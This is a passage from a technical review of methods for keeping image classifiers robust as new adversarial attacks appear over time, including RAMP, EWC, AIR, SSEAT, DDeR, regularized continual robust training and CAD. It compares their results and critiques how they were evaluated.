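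4. The optimizer adjusts the network to reduce L_max + λ · L_KL, with λ = 0.5 for fine-tuning.

The pairing term L_KL covers only images the network gets right under the old attack, because matching a wrong answer would not help.

When training from scratch, RAMP also adds the clean-training changes that agree with the adversarial ones. If g_n and g_a are the clean and adversarial changes to one layer's weights over an epoch, the layer moves by

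β · max(0, cos(g_n, g_a)) · g_n + (1 − β) · g_a

with β = 0.5. For a ResNet-18, the clean training adds six seconds to an epoch of ordinary adversarial training that takes 78.

Jiang and Singh reran E-AT to compare it with RAMP. The table also includes the E-AT results that Croce and Hein reported for networks of the same design, again first trained on ℓ∞ attacks. All figures are percent union accuracy over the three norms.

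| Data and network | E-AT, Croce and Hein | E-AT, Jiang and Singh | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 26.7 | 23.4 | 29.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 20.9 |

RAMP beats the rerun E-AT in every comparison, but it no longer leads on either ResNet-50 against E-AT's original results. Different test images may explain part of this discrepancy, since Croce and Hein tested their large CIFAR-10 networks on only 1,000 images.

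On WRN-70-16, RAMP and E-AT had almost the same accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks (54.7% and 54.4%) and ℓ1 attacks (57.9% and 58.0%), but RAMP's union accuracy was 1.7 points higher. RAMP more often classified the same images correctly under the different attacks, which suggests that the pairing loss works as designed. Accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was 65.6% before fine-tuning, and RAMP preserved hardly any more of it than E-AT did.

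RAMP's advantage is smaller over MAX, which trains on the worst-case attack across all three norms. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 44.6% union accuracy with RAMP and 44.0% with MAX, a difference within the variation between runs. When Jiang and Singh tripled the ℓ2 radius to 1.5 and fine-tuned, E-AT reached 31.5%, MAX 36.6% and RAMP 36.9%. Most of that gain over E-AT probably comes from training on the ℓ2 attack, which E-AT leaves out. RAMP still takes less compute than MAX because it runs two attacks per image instead of three.

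RAMP's multi-norm training also helped a little against attacks outside these norms. On six unseen attacks, including fog, snow and elastic warps, a WRN-28-10 trained with RAMP had 26.1% union accuracy, compared with 24.4% for MAX and 21.9% for E-AT.

### EWC: holding important weights in place

A defender who can't run the old attacks needs another way to preserve what the model learned from them. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task:

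L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ_old)²

Here θᵢ_old is the value of weight i before the update, and Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. Fᵢ is the squared derivative, with respect to weight i, of the log-probability the model gives to an answer, averaged over examples. If small changes in a weight strongly affect the model's answers, Fᵢ is large and the penalty keeps that weight near its old value. Less important weights can move more freely to fit the new task.

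The importances are entries on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. *Continual Learning* (2020) explains that the full matrix would need an entry for every pair of weights, while the diagonal needs only one number per weight. The defender therefore stores two numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance. Estimating the importances need not take long, since *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 CIFAR-10 images gave a stable estimate.

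To preserve robustness, the defender should compute the importances on attacked images, since the weights that matter for clean accuracy may differ from those that matter under attack. The defender needs the old attack once, before the update. The diagonal penalty also ignores interactions between weights, so it can allow several changes that are harmless individually but do a lot of damage together.

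### AIR: asking the previous model

Zhou and Hua also assume that the defender may lose access to the old attack data, for example because of privacy rules. Their method, anisotropic and isotropic replay (AIR), keeps a copy of the previous model and trains the new one to reproduce its outputs, a technique called distillation.

The previous model's answers to the new attack's examples may be wrong, so copying them directly would conflict with learning the correct labels. AIR therefore compares the models on modified examples:

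1. The new attack alters a batch of images X, and the model trains on them with their correct labels. This gives the usual adversarial training loss, L_AT.
2. AIR adds Gaussian noise to X, then randomly rotates, crops, flips or erases parts of the images. L_IR is the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on the results.
3. It blends each image in X with another from the same batch, giving the first a random weight α between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second a weight of 1 − α. L_AR is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on the blends.
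4. A further penalty, L_reg, encourages the new model to give the same predictions for X as for its noisy versions.

The total loss is

L = L_AT + λ_SD · (L_IR + L_AR) + λ_reg · L_reg

The noise partly breaks up the new attack's pattern, and the blends lie between images of different classes. Zhou and Hua hope that agreement with the old model on both kinds of input will carry over to the old attack's examples, which also lie close to the original images. For the blends, they first tried averaging the old model's outputs on the two separate images, but training sometimes collapsed, so AIR uses the old model's output on the blended image instead.

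The table shows the networks' percent accuracy after training on PGD attacks and then FGSM attacks. Feature extraction usually freezes the network's internal features and trains only the final classifier. Less-forgetting learning penalizes changes in those features. Joint training trains on both attacks together.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
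| Newest attack only | 17.14 | 60.24 | 20.89 | 30.47 |
| EWC | 24.44 | 45.18 | 20.16 | 24.32 |
| Less-forgetting learning | 24.18 | 46.71 | 19.19 | 23.85 |
| Feature extraction | 42.51 | 44.54 | 19.54 | 24.08 |
| AIR | 43.00 | 52.26 | 23.40 | 27.51 |
| Joint training | 42.56 | 49.81 | 21.45 | 35.27 |

On CIFAR-10, AIR slightly exceeded joint training on both attacks. Its 0.44-point lead on PGD is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point for a single accuracy measured on 10,000 test images. Zhou and Hua acknowledge that AIR's performance fluctuates and suggest monitoring training to choose a better model. EWC recovered only seven points of PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost 15 points on FGSM. It worked much better on MNIST, where it raised PGD accuracy from 2.56% to 94.77%.

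The comparison omits the obvious alternative of skipping the FGSM update. FGSM searches the same perturbation ball as PGD, but less thoroughly, so the network whose training stopped after PGD, with 45.52% accuracy against PGD, should do about as well or better against FGSM. Skipping the update would have preserved more PGD robustness than AIR did.

The 17.14% result looks at least partly like catastrophic overfitting to the single FGSM step rather than forgetting. AIR's noisy inputs could prevent such overfitting even without the old model. To test this, researchers could keep AIR's noise and blending but replace the old model's predictions with the correct labels, mixed in the same proportions for the blends. If PGD accuracy stayed near 43%, the old model's predictions would not explain the gain.

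The experiment that varied the attack's radius is closer to a real change of threat model. After training on the strong attack and then the weak one, accuracy against the strong attack was 10.89% with no remedy, 29.09% with AIR and 36.57% with joint training. AIR closed about 70% of the gap between no remedy and joint training, although the paper's inconsistent radii make this result hard to interpret.

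### SSEAT: a small buffer and distillation

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, combined distillation with a store of past examples. Their method, SSEAT, first trains a ResNet-18 on clean images, then learns one attack at a time. The sequences include variants of PGD that add momentum or transform the image during the search. Each stage works as follows:

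1. The model trains on 1,000 images altered by the new attack and on up to 1,000 examples from earlier stages.
2. For the stored examples, the loss also includes a penalty on the difference between the old and new models' predictions. The two models see separately augmented and attacked versions of the same image.
3. To choose the next store, SSEAT makes several copies of each example with changes such as colour shifts or missing patches. An example's uncertainty is one minus the share of copies that receive the most common answer.
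4. SSEAT sorts the old and new examples by uncertainty and keeps them at regular intervals, so the store includes both typical examples and ones near the boundary between classes.

Each time, SSEAT keeps half of a pool of 1,000 new examples and 1,000 stored ones, so this experiment provides little evidence about selection from a long history.

After training on five attacks on CIFAR-10, SSEAT had 74.10% to 78.35% accuracy on the attacks and 81.92% on clean images. Sequential training without the replay store or the distillation penalty had 68.21% to 73.35% on the attacks and 60.52% on clean images, so SSEAT mainly improved clean accuracy.

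The sequentially trained network was more accurate on every set of attacked images than on clean ones, which should never happen with effective attacks. It had probably learned to recognize traces of the attacks, and the test examples did not target its current weaknesses.

Wang, Ye and colleagues report all their results "under the black-box condition", meaning the attacker cannot use the model's gradients. They seem to have generated the test images beforehand on another model. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) calls this a static test, as opposed to a targeted test, which attacks the model under evaluation.

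Static tests can make a network look much more robust than it is. In the same paper, a network trained with ordinary PGD adversarial training had 78.04% accuracy against PGD, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% when they attacked their own network directly. SSEAT's accuracy against 20-step PGD fell only from 78.4% to 76.7% when the radius increased from 8/255 to 32/255. Dai and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 fell from 47.47% to 28.09% under a direct attack when the radius increased only to 12/255.

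### DDeR: a separate route for each attack

Replay, EWC and distillation all change weights that the old defence depends on. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, instead combine several expert networks using a gate that sets how much each expert contributes for a given input. They extend it to a new kind of alteration by adding experts and retraining the gate.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) applied a similar idea to a sequence of attacks. Its method, DDeR, builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. DDeR keeps CLIP's weights frozen, and its experts are LoRA modules, small sets of trainable weights that adjust the frozen network's calculations.

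All attacks share the experts, but each attack has its own router, a single layer that decides which experts to use. For image features f, router t computes

w = softmax( top-k( Rₜ(f) ) )

and the output is the sum of the experts' outputs weighted by w. Only the k highest-scoring experts contribute. When a new attack arrives, DDeR adds a router and trains the experts further. It then averages the weights of the most active old experts with their new versions, half and half, to retain earlier knowledge.

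At test time, DDeR must guess which router to use. A component called the sentinel learns a text prompt for each attack and chooses the router whose prompt best matches the image's CLIP features. Training the sentinel on only the newest attack would not teach it to recognize the earlier ones, so DDeR stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features from each past stage. It then generates artificial features

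f = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ

with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. The sentinel trains on these along with the new attack's features, so the defender doesn't need to keep old images.

On ImageNet, DDeR learned FGSM, PGD, two attacks designed to make small changes (CW and DeepFool) and AutoAttack. Its final accuracy was 67.38% to 69.79% on the attacks and 70.34% on clean images, while SSEAT's was 56.84% to 59.41% and 61.01%. Choosing among separate routers appears to have helped DDeR most. With only shared experts and routers, its accuracy against FGSM was 54.17%. Adding the sentinel raised this to 63.91%, and then adding the artificial features raised it to 68.56%. CLIP's pretraining could explain part of DDeR's lead if the other methods didn't also start from CLIP.

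These figures also seem too high for a direct attack. Croce and Hein's XCiT-S, trained specifically against ℓ∞ attacks, had 41.7% accuracy within a radius of 4/255, while DDeR had 67.38% against PGD within 8/255. AutoAttack, normally the harder test, reduced accuracy less than ordinary PGD. A plain network trained on the same sequence was more accurate under AutoAttack (50.38%) than on clean images (49.33%). Wang, Wang and Qian appear to have tested the network on attacked images generated in advance, as with SSEAT.

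DDeR's lead was smaller on a sequence that varied PGD's radius and number of steps. Against the strongest attack, with a radius of 16/255, DDeR had 24.12% accuracy, compared with 22.71% for ordinary adversarial training with distillation between stages.

A router gives attackers another target. They could try to make the sentinel choose the wrong router while making the chosen experts give a wrong answer, but Wang, Wang and Qian report no such test. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) measured how attacks on an image model with routed experts changed which experts the model used. The model still resisted attacks better than a similar model without routing, perhaps because competing experts gave similar outputs near the point where the router switches. DDeR's routes are meant to specialize, so DDeR may not have this protection.

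A convincing test of DDeR would attack the whole system at once, using gradients from both the sentinel and the experts. Attacking only the router would not be enough, because *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) tested the router and the experts separately and found the experts more vulnerable.

### What each method needs

Every method in the table needs labelled images altered by the new attack. They differ in what else the defender must have.

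| Method | Needs old attack code during update | Keeps from earlier stages | Adds to the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| RAMP | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| EWC | No | Old weights and their importances | Nothing |
| AIR | No | The previous model | Nothing |
| SSEAT | No | 1,000 examples and the previous model | Nothing |
| DDeR | No | Feature statistics and some expert weights | A router and a text prompt per attack |

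Replay and RAMP suit a company that is updating its own model and can run every known attack. AIR would be more useful to someone who receives a trained model without its attack history. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) studies an even harder setting, in which the defender gets only a few examples of each new attack.

Zhou and Hua's definition of the task assumes that the attack's identity is available at test time, which would be unrealistic because attackers don't disclose their methods. AIR doesn't need this information because it uses one network for every input. The other methods don't need it either, but DDeR depends on accurate predictions from its sentinel.

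DDeR's main practical advantage is that it trains about 58,000 parameters, compared with 83 million for SSEAT, and uses about 40% less memory during training.

### Why the accuracies are not comparable

The methods with the highest reported accuracies also had the easiest tests.

| Method | Attacks in the sequence | Main test | Union accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, Recolor | AutoAttack for ℓp; direct searches for the others | Yes |
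| RAMP | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack | Yes |
| AIR | FGSM and PGD, mostly in one ℓ∞ ball | FGSM and PGD | No |
| SSEAT | Several searches of one ℓ∞ ball | Black-box examples | No |
| DDeR | Mostly ℓ∞ searches; one sequence of three norms | Apparently examples generated in advance | Only for the three norms |

AIR and SSEAT mainly test whether a network stays robust to earlier attacks when the attacks differ only in how they search the same perturbation ball, so their sequences provide little evidence about learning robustness to warps after pixel changes. DDeR's sequences are more varied and include an attack that changes only a few pixels.

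Zhou and Hua did not use AutoAttack because people normally use it to evaluate models, not to train them. That is a good reason to leave it out of training, but they could still have tested the finished network with it. DDeR included AutoAttack as a training stage, but accuracy on stored AutoAttack examples doesn't show how well the finished model would withstand new attacks generated against it.

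The missing union accuracies matter too, because security depends on the worst attack for each image, not the average over attacks, as *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) argues.

DDeR's only union result, 38.21% on ImageNet, is not directly comparable with RAMP's 29.1% because the attack limits differed. RAMP used an ℓ1 radius of 255 and an ℓ2 radius of 2, while DDeR used 12 and 0.5, the usual values for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. DDeR's ℓ∞ radius was twice RAMP's, so neither test was harder in every respect. For all seven methods in DDeR's comparison, union accuracy equals ℓ1 accuracy to two decimal places. This could happen if the ℓ1 attack fooled each network on every image that the other attacks did, but it may mean that the paper reports the lowest of the three accuracies instead of checking each image under all three attacks.

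A fair comparison would train AIR, SSEAT, DDeR and plain replay from the same starting network, for the same amount of time, on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor attacks, then rerun every attack on each finished model. Until someone does this, plain replay has the strongest evidence for preserving robustness when the threat model itself changes.

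## Combining regularization with repeated fine-tuning

Replay limits how much robustness a model loses when it learns a new attack. ALR, the penalty on how far an attack can move the logits, gives the model some robustness before the new attack appears. In 2025, Dai and colleagues combined the two in regularized continual robust training (regularized CRT), which they call the first defence designed specifically for CAR.

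### The procedure

On CIFAR-10, with a WRN-28-10, regularized CRT works as follows:

1. Before release, the defender trains for 100 epochs on the one known attack, with the ALR term added.
2. When a new attack appears, the defender adds it to the list of known attacks and continues training the current model, at a hundredth of the original learning rate.
3. For each batch, the defender picks one attack from the list, with probability proportional to the model's recent error under it. This extends Croce and Hein's sampling rule from ℓp attacks to attacks of any kind.
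4. The network trains on images altered by that attack. The ALR term uses the same attack, which keeps its cost down.
5. After ten epochs, the defender releases the version from the epoch that did best on the known attacks and waits for the next one.

The weight λ was 0.5, except in the initial ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, where it was 1.

The sampling rule assigns few batches to a new attack that the model already resists. The regularized ℓ2 network failed on 30% of test images under ℓ2 attacks and 52% under StAdv. If its errors on the training images were similar, the first update would initially use StAdv for about 63% of batches. When Recolor was added, the network already withstood it on 72% of images, so Recolor would get about 17% of batches and ℓ∞ about 39%.

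### Four attacks with replay and the penalty

The table gives percent accuracy as this procedure moves through the same ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and Recolor sequence as before. The last column gives union accuracy for sampled replay with no penalty at any stage.

| Latest attack learned | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolor | Union so far | Union so far, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (release) | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 69.70 |
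| StAdv | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 48.13 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 28.96 |
| Recolor | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 29.44 |

The penalty raised union accuracy after every update, and by 5.5 points after the last. It also raised final clean accuracy by a point. The three updates took 9.7 hours in total, compared with 7.0 without the penalty.

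Most of the final gain came from StAdv, a spatial warping attack, on which accuracy was 13.7 points higher with the penalty than without it. Accuracy was 4.3 points higher on Recolor and almost the same on ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The large share from StAdv makes the result less certain, because the four-attack test probably overstates robustness to warps.

The penalty also prevented less forgetting than the union figures suggest. Learning StAdv lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 10.7 points with the penalty and 11.8 without it. Over the next two updates, StAdv accuracy fell by 6.6 points with the penalty and 9.5 without it. The regularized network ended up more robust to StAdv mainly because it learned that attack better initially.

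An update that defended against one attack could make the network more vulnerable to attacks that had not yet appeared. Fine-tuning on StAdv cut the network's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks from 34.00% to 15.36%, and its union accuracy over all four attacks from 31.27% to 15.29%.

### The penalty without replay

Dai and colleagues also ran the sequence while training on only the newest attack. The penalty also applied only to that attack, so the objective included no term for the earlier ones.

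| Latest attack learned | Union so far, no penalty | Union so far, with ALR |
|---|---|---|
| StAdv | 41.05% | 55.04% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.95% | 36.66% |
| Recolor | 2.49% | 19.20% |

Here the penalty greatly reduced forgetting. With it, learning StAdv lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 7.6 points instead of 24.3. After the ℓ∞ update, the network trained with only the penalty had slightly higher union accuracy than the one trained with both replay and the penalty, so a defender who stopped there might have concluded that replay was unnecessary.

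The Recolor update, however, cut StAdv accuracy from 47.33% to 25.77% and ℓ∞ accuracy from 42.08% to 27.43%. Running each update for 25 epochs instead of ten lowered the final union accuracy further, to 17.21%. The penalty can slow forgetting for a while, but it is not a substitute for replay.

### Slower methods that do better

On this sequence, MAX, which trains on the most damaging known attack for each image, ended with higher union accuracy than regularized CRT. It reached 36.02% when fine-tuned without a penalty and 37.44% when trained from scratch.

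Training from scratch with MAX took 61.09 hours, compared with 26.86 for regularized CRT, including initial training. Fine-tuning with MAX took 26.75 hours including initial training, so it was no slower than regularized CRT over the whole sequence. However, its updates took longer, at 18.1 hours in total compared with 9.7, and a defender under attack has to wait for the updates because only the initial training is already done.

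Some of these times are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives different values. It lists 55.54 hours for MAX from scratch, and a shorter time for the regularized initial training that would reduce the total for regularized CRT to about 21 hours.

In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues say that the method is over three times as fast as training from scratch at each step. This holds even against the fastest alternative, which trains from scratch on one randomly chosen attack per batch. That alternative took 10.9 to 12.4 hours per step, while a regularized update took 2.9 to 3.5. Random training from scratch also ended with lower union accuracy, at 30.76%.

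Regularized CRT had a clean accuracy of 87.62%, about four points higher than MAX fine-tuning and three higher than MAX training from scratch. It also had the highest average accuracy over the four attacks, at 58.85%, compared with 57.71% for MAX fine-tuning and 54.50% for the best network trained from scratch.

Longer updates narrow the gap in union accuracy. With 25 epochs per update, regularized CRT reached 36.83%, but each update took about seven hours or more. With the penalty on the features before the last layer instead of the logits, it reached 37.15% in ten epochs. That version had done worse than the logit penalty before any updates, and it lowered final clean accuracy to 83.94%.

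### Other datasets and another order

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and with a second attack sequence of ℓ∞, StAdv, Recolor and then ℓ2. Each update lasted ten epochs. The table shows final union accuracy over the four attacks, in percent.

| Data | First attack | Sampled replay | Sampled replay with ALR | MAX fine-tuning | MAX from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
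| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 29.44 | 34.92 | 36.02 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 37.23 | 38.24 | 41.48 | 37.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 10.57 | 8.11 | 14.55 | 18.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 15.83 | 15.96 | 18.61 | 19.15 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 36.31 | 42.62 | 41.40 | 55.31 |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 50.55 | 51.95 | 54.19 | 55.31 |

The penalty clearly helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette when ℓ2 came first. In the three sequences that started with ℓ∞, it added at most 1.4 points, and on CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 first it lowered union accuracy by 2.5 points. MAX fine-tuning beat regularized CRT in five of the six sequences, and training from scratch beat regularized CRT on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. On ImageNette with ℓ2 first, training from scratch was almost 13 points better and took 14.6 hours, so a defender who has a day for training should probably retrain from scratch.

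Starting with ℓ∞ gave higher final union accuracy on every dataset and for every method that fine-tunes. By the end of most of these runs, ℓ∞ attacks were the hardest of the four to resist, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that the best starting norm depends on which attack is hardest. On CIFAR-10, MAX fine-tuning from an ℓ∞ start beat MAX training from scratch by four points, so training from scratch is not an upper limit on what updates can achieve.

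In five of the six sequences, the last regularized update lowered union accuracy over the four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ first, union accuracy fell from 40.69% to 38.24% when the network learned ℓ2. On ImageNette with ℓ∞ first, it was 52.92% at release and 51.95% after all three updates, so never updating would have been slightly better. The last update with MAX raised union accuracy in all six sequences.

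How the best epoch was chosen for each method may explain part of this difference. For MAX, Dai and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest union accuracy over the known attacks. For sampled replay, they tested each batch against one randomly picked attack, which is closer to measuring average accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 as the first attack, the penalty barely changed average accuracy (27.42% without it and 27.21% with it), but StAdv accuracy fell from 19.78% to 10.89% while ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 16.55% to 21.36%. Such changes would hardly affect the result of the random test, although they make worst-case accuracy much lower.

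A defender can avoid some of these losses by choosing the epoch with the best union accuracy and testing the old model on the new attack before replacing it. If the old model does better on the full list of attacks, the defender has no reason to release the update.

The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since Dai and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs for these sequences. No other group appears to have published a replication since the conference version came out in July 2025. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related but harder problem, in which the defender has only a few attacked examples at each stage.

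### Before release or during updates?

The sequences use the penalty both before release and during updates, so they can't show which use helps more. Dai and colleagues tested the two uses separately on ImageNette. They trained one ResNet-18 on each of twelve attacks, then fine-tuned each model on every attack, which gave 144 pairs of attacks. When a pair repeated the same kind of attack, they raised the limit for the second. They used sampled replay for all fine-tuning and measured union accuracy over the two attacks in each pair.

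Adding a penalty only during initial training generally raised union accuracy after fine-tuning. ALR and VR helped more consistently than random noise, which also helped. A regularized model usually starts with some robustness to the new attack, so it has less to learn during fine-tuning.

ALR still raised union accuracy for most pairs of attacks when the penalty was applied only during fine-tuning. The gain was 8.66 points when a network trained on StAdv was fine-tuned against the kaleidoscope attack, and 7.85 when one trained on ℓ2 was fine-tuned against snow. ALR also lowered clean accuracy. Its effect on accuracy against the first attack varied, but was generally negative when the new attack was ℓ∞. ALR therefore seems to improve robustness to the new attack more reliably than it preserves robustness to the old one, at least when replay is already in use.

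Random noise during fine-tuning usually did harm. Uniform noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs, and Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

The contrast probably arises because the tests include different attacks. In initial training, noise had lowered accuracy against the training attack and raised it against some attacks left out of training. The tests of released models included many left-out attacks, so the gains outweighed the losses. After fine-tuning, both attacks in the pair are training attacks, so the test measures the accuracy lost to noise but not what noise might gain against left-out attacks.

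When noise is used only in the initial training, later updates can also recover some of the lost robustness to the first attack, because they replay that attack without noise. To find out whether noise during fine-tuning helps at all, researchers would need to test the updated networks on the other ten attacks. A defender who expects more attacks would care about those results as much as the results on the two known attacks.

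### Which methods achieve CAR?

CAR sets a loose limit on the loss when a new attack arrives and a strict one after the grace period. Suppose the loss is the share of test images on which at least one known attack succeeds. Let the loose limit be 85%, the strict limit 70% and the grace period 12 hours. The table applies these values to the CIFAR-10 sequence that begins with ℓ2, assuming that the defender starts each update as soon as an attack appears and finishes it before the next one arrives.

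| Method | Highest loss when an attack arrives | Highest loss after an update | Longest update | Achieves CAR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | At least 97.9% | 97.5% | 3.1 hours | No |
| Newest attack only, with ALR | About 79% | 80.8% | 4.2 hours | No |
| Sampled replay | At least 97.9% | 71.0% | 2.4 hours | No |
| Sampled replay, with ALR | 84.7% | 65.1% | 3.5 hours | Yes |
| MAX fine-tuning | At least 97.9% | 64.8% | 8.5 hours | No |
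| MAX from scratch each time | At least 97.9% | 64.8% | 79.0 hours | No |

The methods without a penalty all fail when StAdv arrives, because the released ℓ2 network is robust to it on only 2.08% of images. No update can correct this, since the loose limit applies before the defender can respond. MAX fine-tuning meets the other two requirements. Retraining from scratch also does not finish within the grace period. Training with ALR on only the newest attack meets every requirement until Recolor arrives.

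Regularized CRT narrowly passes. Its highest loss when a new attack appeared was 84.7%, for ℓ∞ attacks after the StAdv update, so it would fail under the earlier timeline's loose limit of 80%. Under that timeline's strict limit of 50%, every method would fail once ℓ∞ attacks were known. If the strict limit were 65%, MAX fine-tuning would meet it and regularized CRT would miss it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

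A stronger search for warps could also change the result. In the twelve-attack test, an ℓ2 network trained with half the penalty weight classified only 17.44% of images correctly under StAdv. A similar result here would mean a loss of at least 82.6% when StAdv arrived. The regularized network might do better because its penalty was stronger, but 82.6% is already close to the 85% limit.

The results suggest using ALR before release and MAX for the updates, since ALR lowered the loss most when StAdv was introduced and MAX usually gave the lowest loss afterwards. Dai and colleagues did not report this combination. It would still need to improve robustness to ℓ∞ attacks after the StAdv update, which left even the regularized networks vulnerable to them on more than three-quarters of images.

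## Adapting from a few examples of the new attack

Regularized CRT requires the new attack's algorithm, because it uses that algorithm to alter fresh training images at every step. A defender may have only a few altered images reported by users or a security team, which is closer to the setting of adversarial resilience. The defender can train on those images, use them to choose between existing models, or let the model adapt to each input as it arrives.

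All three options are fast, but old examples don't show what the same attack would produce if rerun on the updated model.

### How Continual Adversarial Defense learns

*Continual Adversarial Defense* describes a system, CAD, that protects an ordinary image classifier, called the target model. The paper sets four requirements:

- The system learns new attacks without forgetting earlier ones.
- It needs only a few examples of each attack.
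- It uses little memory.
- It stays accurate on both clean and attacked images.

CAD adds a second network, the defence model, which has the same architecture as the target model and specializes in attacked images. It works as follows:

1. Before release, the defender trains the defence model on a full set of images altered by PGD. The classifier also has spare classes for future attacks. The loss pushes blends of images from different classes towards the spare ones, which keeps the real classes compact and leaves room for new ones.
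2. When a new attack appears, the defender collects ten labelled examples per class and discards those the defence model already gets right.
3. CAD treats each class under the new attack as a separate class. With N original classes numbered from 0, an image of class y altered by new attack i gets the label y + N·i. Dividing the predicted label by N and taking the remainder gives the original class. On CIFAR-10, cats are class 3, so a cat altered by the second new attack gets the label 23.
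4. The defender freezes the defence model's feature extractor and trains only the new part of its classifier, for four epochs.
5. CAD stores one feature vector, or prototype, for each class under each attack, and includes these in later training to preserve what the classifier has learned. The prototypes stay valid because the feature extractor no longer changes.
6. A small third network, the weight estimator, gives each input two weights, w₁ and w₂. The system's output is w₁ times the target model's logits plus w₂ times the defence model's. The defender trains the estimator once, on clean images and artificially disturbed copies.

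On CIFAR-10, the prototypes take about 25 kilobytes per attack. Storing the 100 examples instead would take about 300 kilobytes, which is still negligible next to the model's 141 megabytes. The saving matters more for larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 1,000 uncompressed examples would take about 150 megabytes per attack.

### Results over successive attacks

The main test of forgetting used CIFAR-10 and eight attacks after PGD: two more ℓ∞ attacks, two ℓ2, two ℓ1 and two that change only a few pixels. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over all attacks so far. CAD takes its spare classes from FACT, a few-example learning method. The last column is for a version of CAD that trains a separate defence model on plentiful examples of each attack.

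| Latest attacks learned | EWC | FACT | CAD | CAD without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| Two more ℓ∞ attacks | 67.0 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| Two ℓ2 attacks | 23.6 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 94.9 |
| Two ℓ1 attacks | 26.9 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 94.6 |
| Two few-pixel attacks | 22.2 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 95.2 |

CAD forgot much less than EWC and did slightly better than FACT, but it had lost 17 points by the end because of its limits on data and memory. Average accuracy fell by 4.6 points at the last attack, so this sequence doesn't support the paper's suggestion that CAD's performance levels off as it learns more attacks.

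In a shorter sequence of four attacks, removing the spare classes lowered the final average from 85.3% to 71.8%, and removing the prototypes lowered it to 78.5%. The number of examples mattered much less. Fifteen per class gave 85.5% and one per class gave 83.4%, so ten images in total were almost enough to learn each attack. The defence model may have learned most of what it needed from PGD, before the new attacks were introduced. Testing it with no new examples would show how much the updates contribute.

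### Whether the attacker can see CAD

CAD's high accuracy depends on what the paper calls a gray-box setting, in which the attacker knows the target model's architecture and training data but not how the defence works. The main experiments are static tests, in which each attack generates images to fool the undefended target model and CAD then classifies them.

Some of the attacks, such as DeepFool, make this kind of test especially easy. They look for the smallest change that fools the target model, so a different network will often still classify the altered input correctly.

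The weight estimator is an obvious weak point. Without it, clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 55.9% but accuracy on attacked images stayed the same, so in these tests the estimator must have separated clean images from attacked ones almost perfectly. If an attacker found alterations that the estimator treated as clean, the system's prediction would depend mostly on the target model, which has 0.6% accuracy against PGD. An attacker could search for such alterations even if the defence were secret, because Square Attack needs only the scores that a system returns.

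The paper also includes a white-box test, in which the attacker can see both the target model and the defence model and attacks them during training and testing. CAD's accuracy against PGD was 51.7%, down from 94.5% in the gray-box test. Even this test doesn't cover learning from a few examples, because the defender had unlimited attacked images and could retrain the feature extractor.

When CAD started from a network that was already robust, it raised white-box accuracy by only 0.8 to 2.4 points over four ℓ∞ attacks. Most of the robustness therefore came from the starting network. CAD also kept more accuracy against PGD than AIR did after learning FGSM (47.5% versus 43.0%), but both attacks search the same ball of perturbations.

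### A newer method for scarce examples

In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang and colleagues replace stored examples with features drawn from a Gaussian mixture, which represents past attacks as several clusters instead of one. They also push clean images away from decision boundaries and balance the training loss across attacks.

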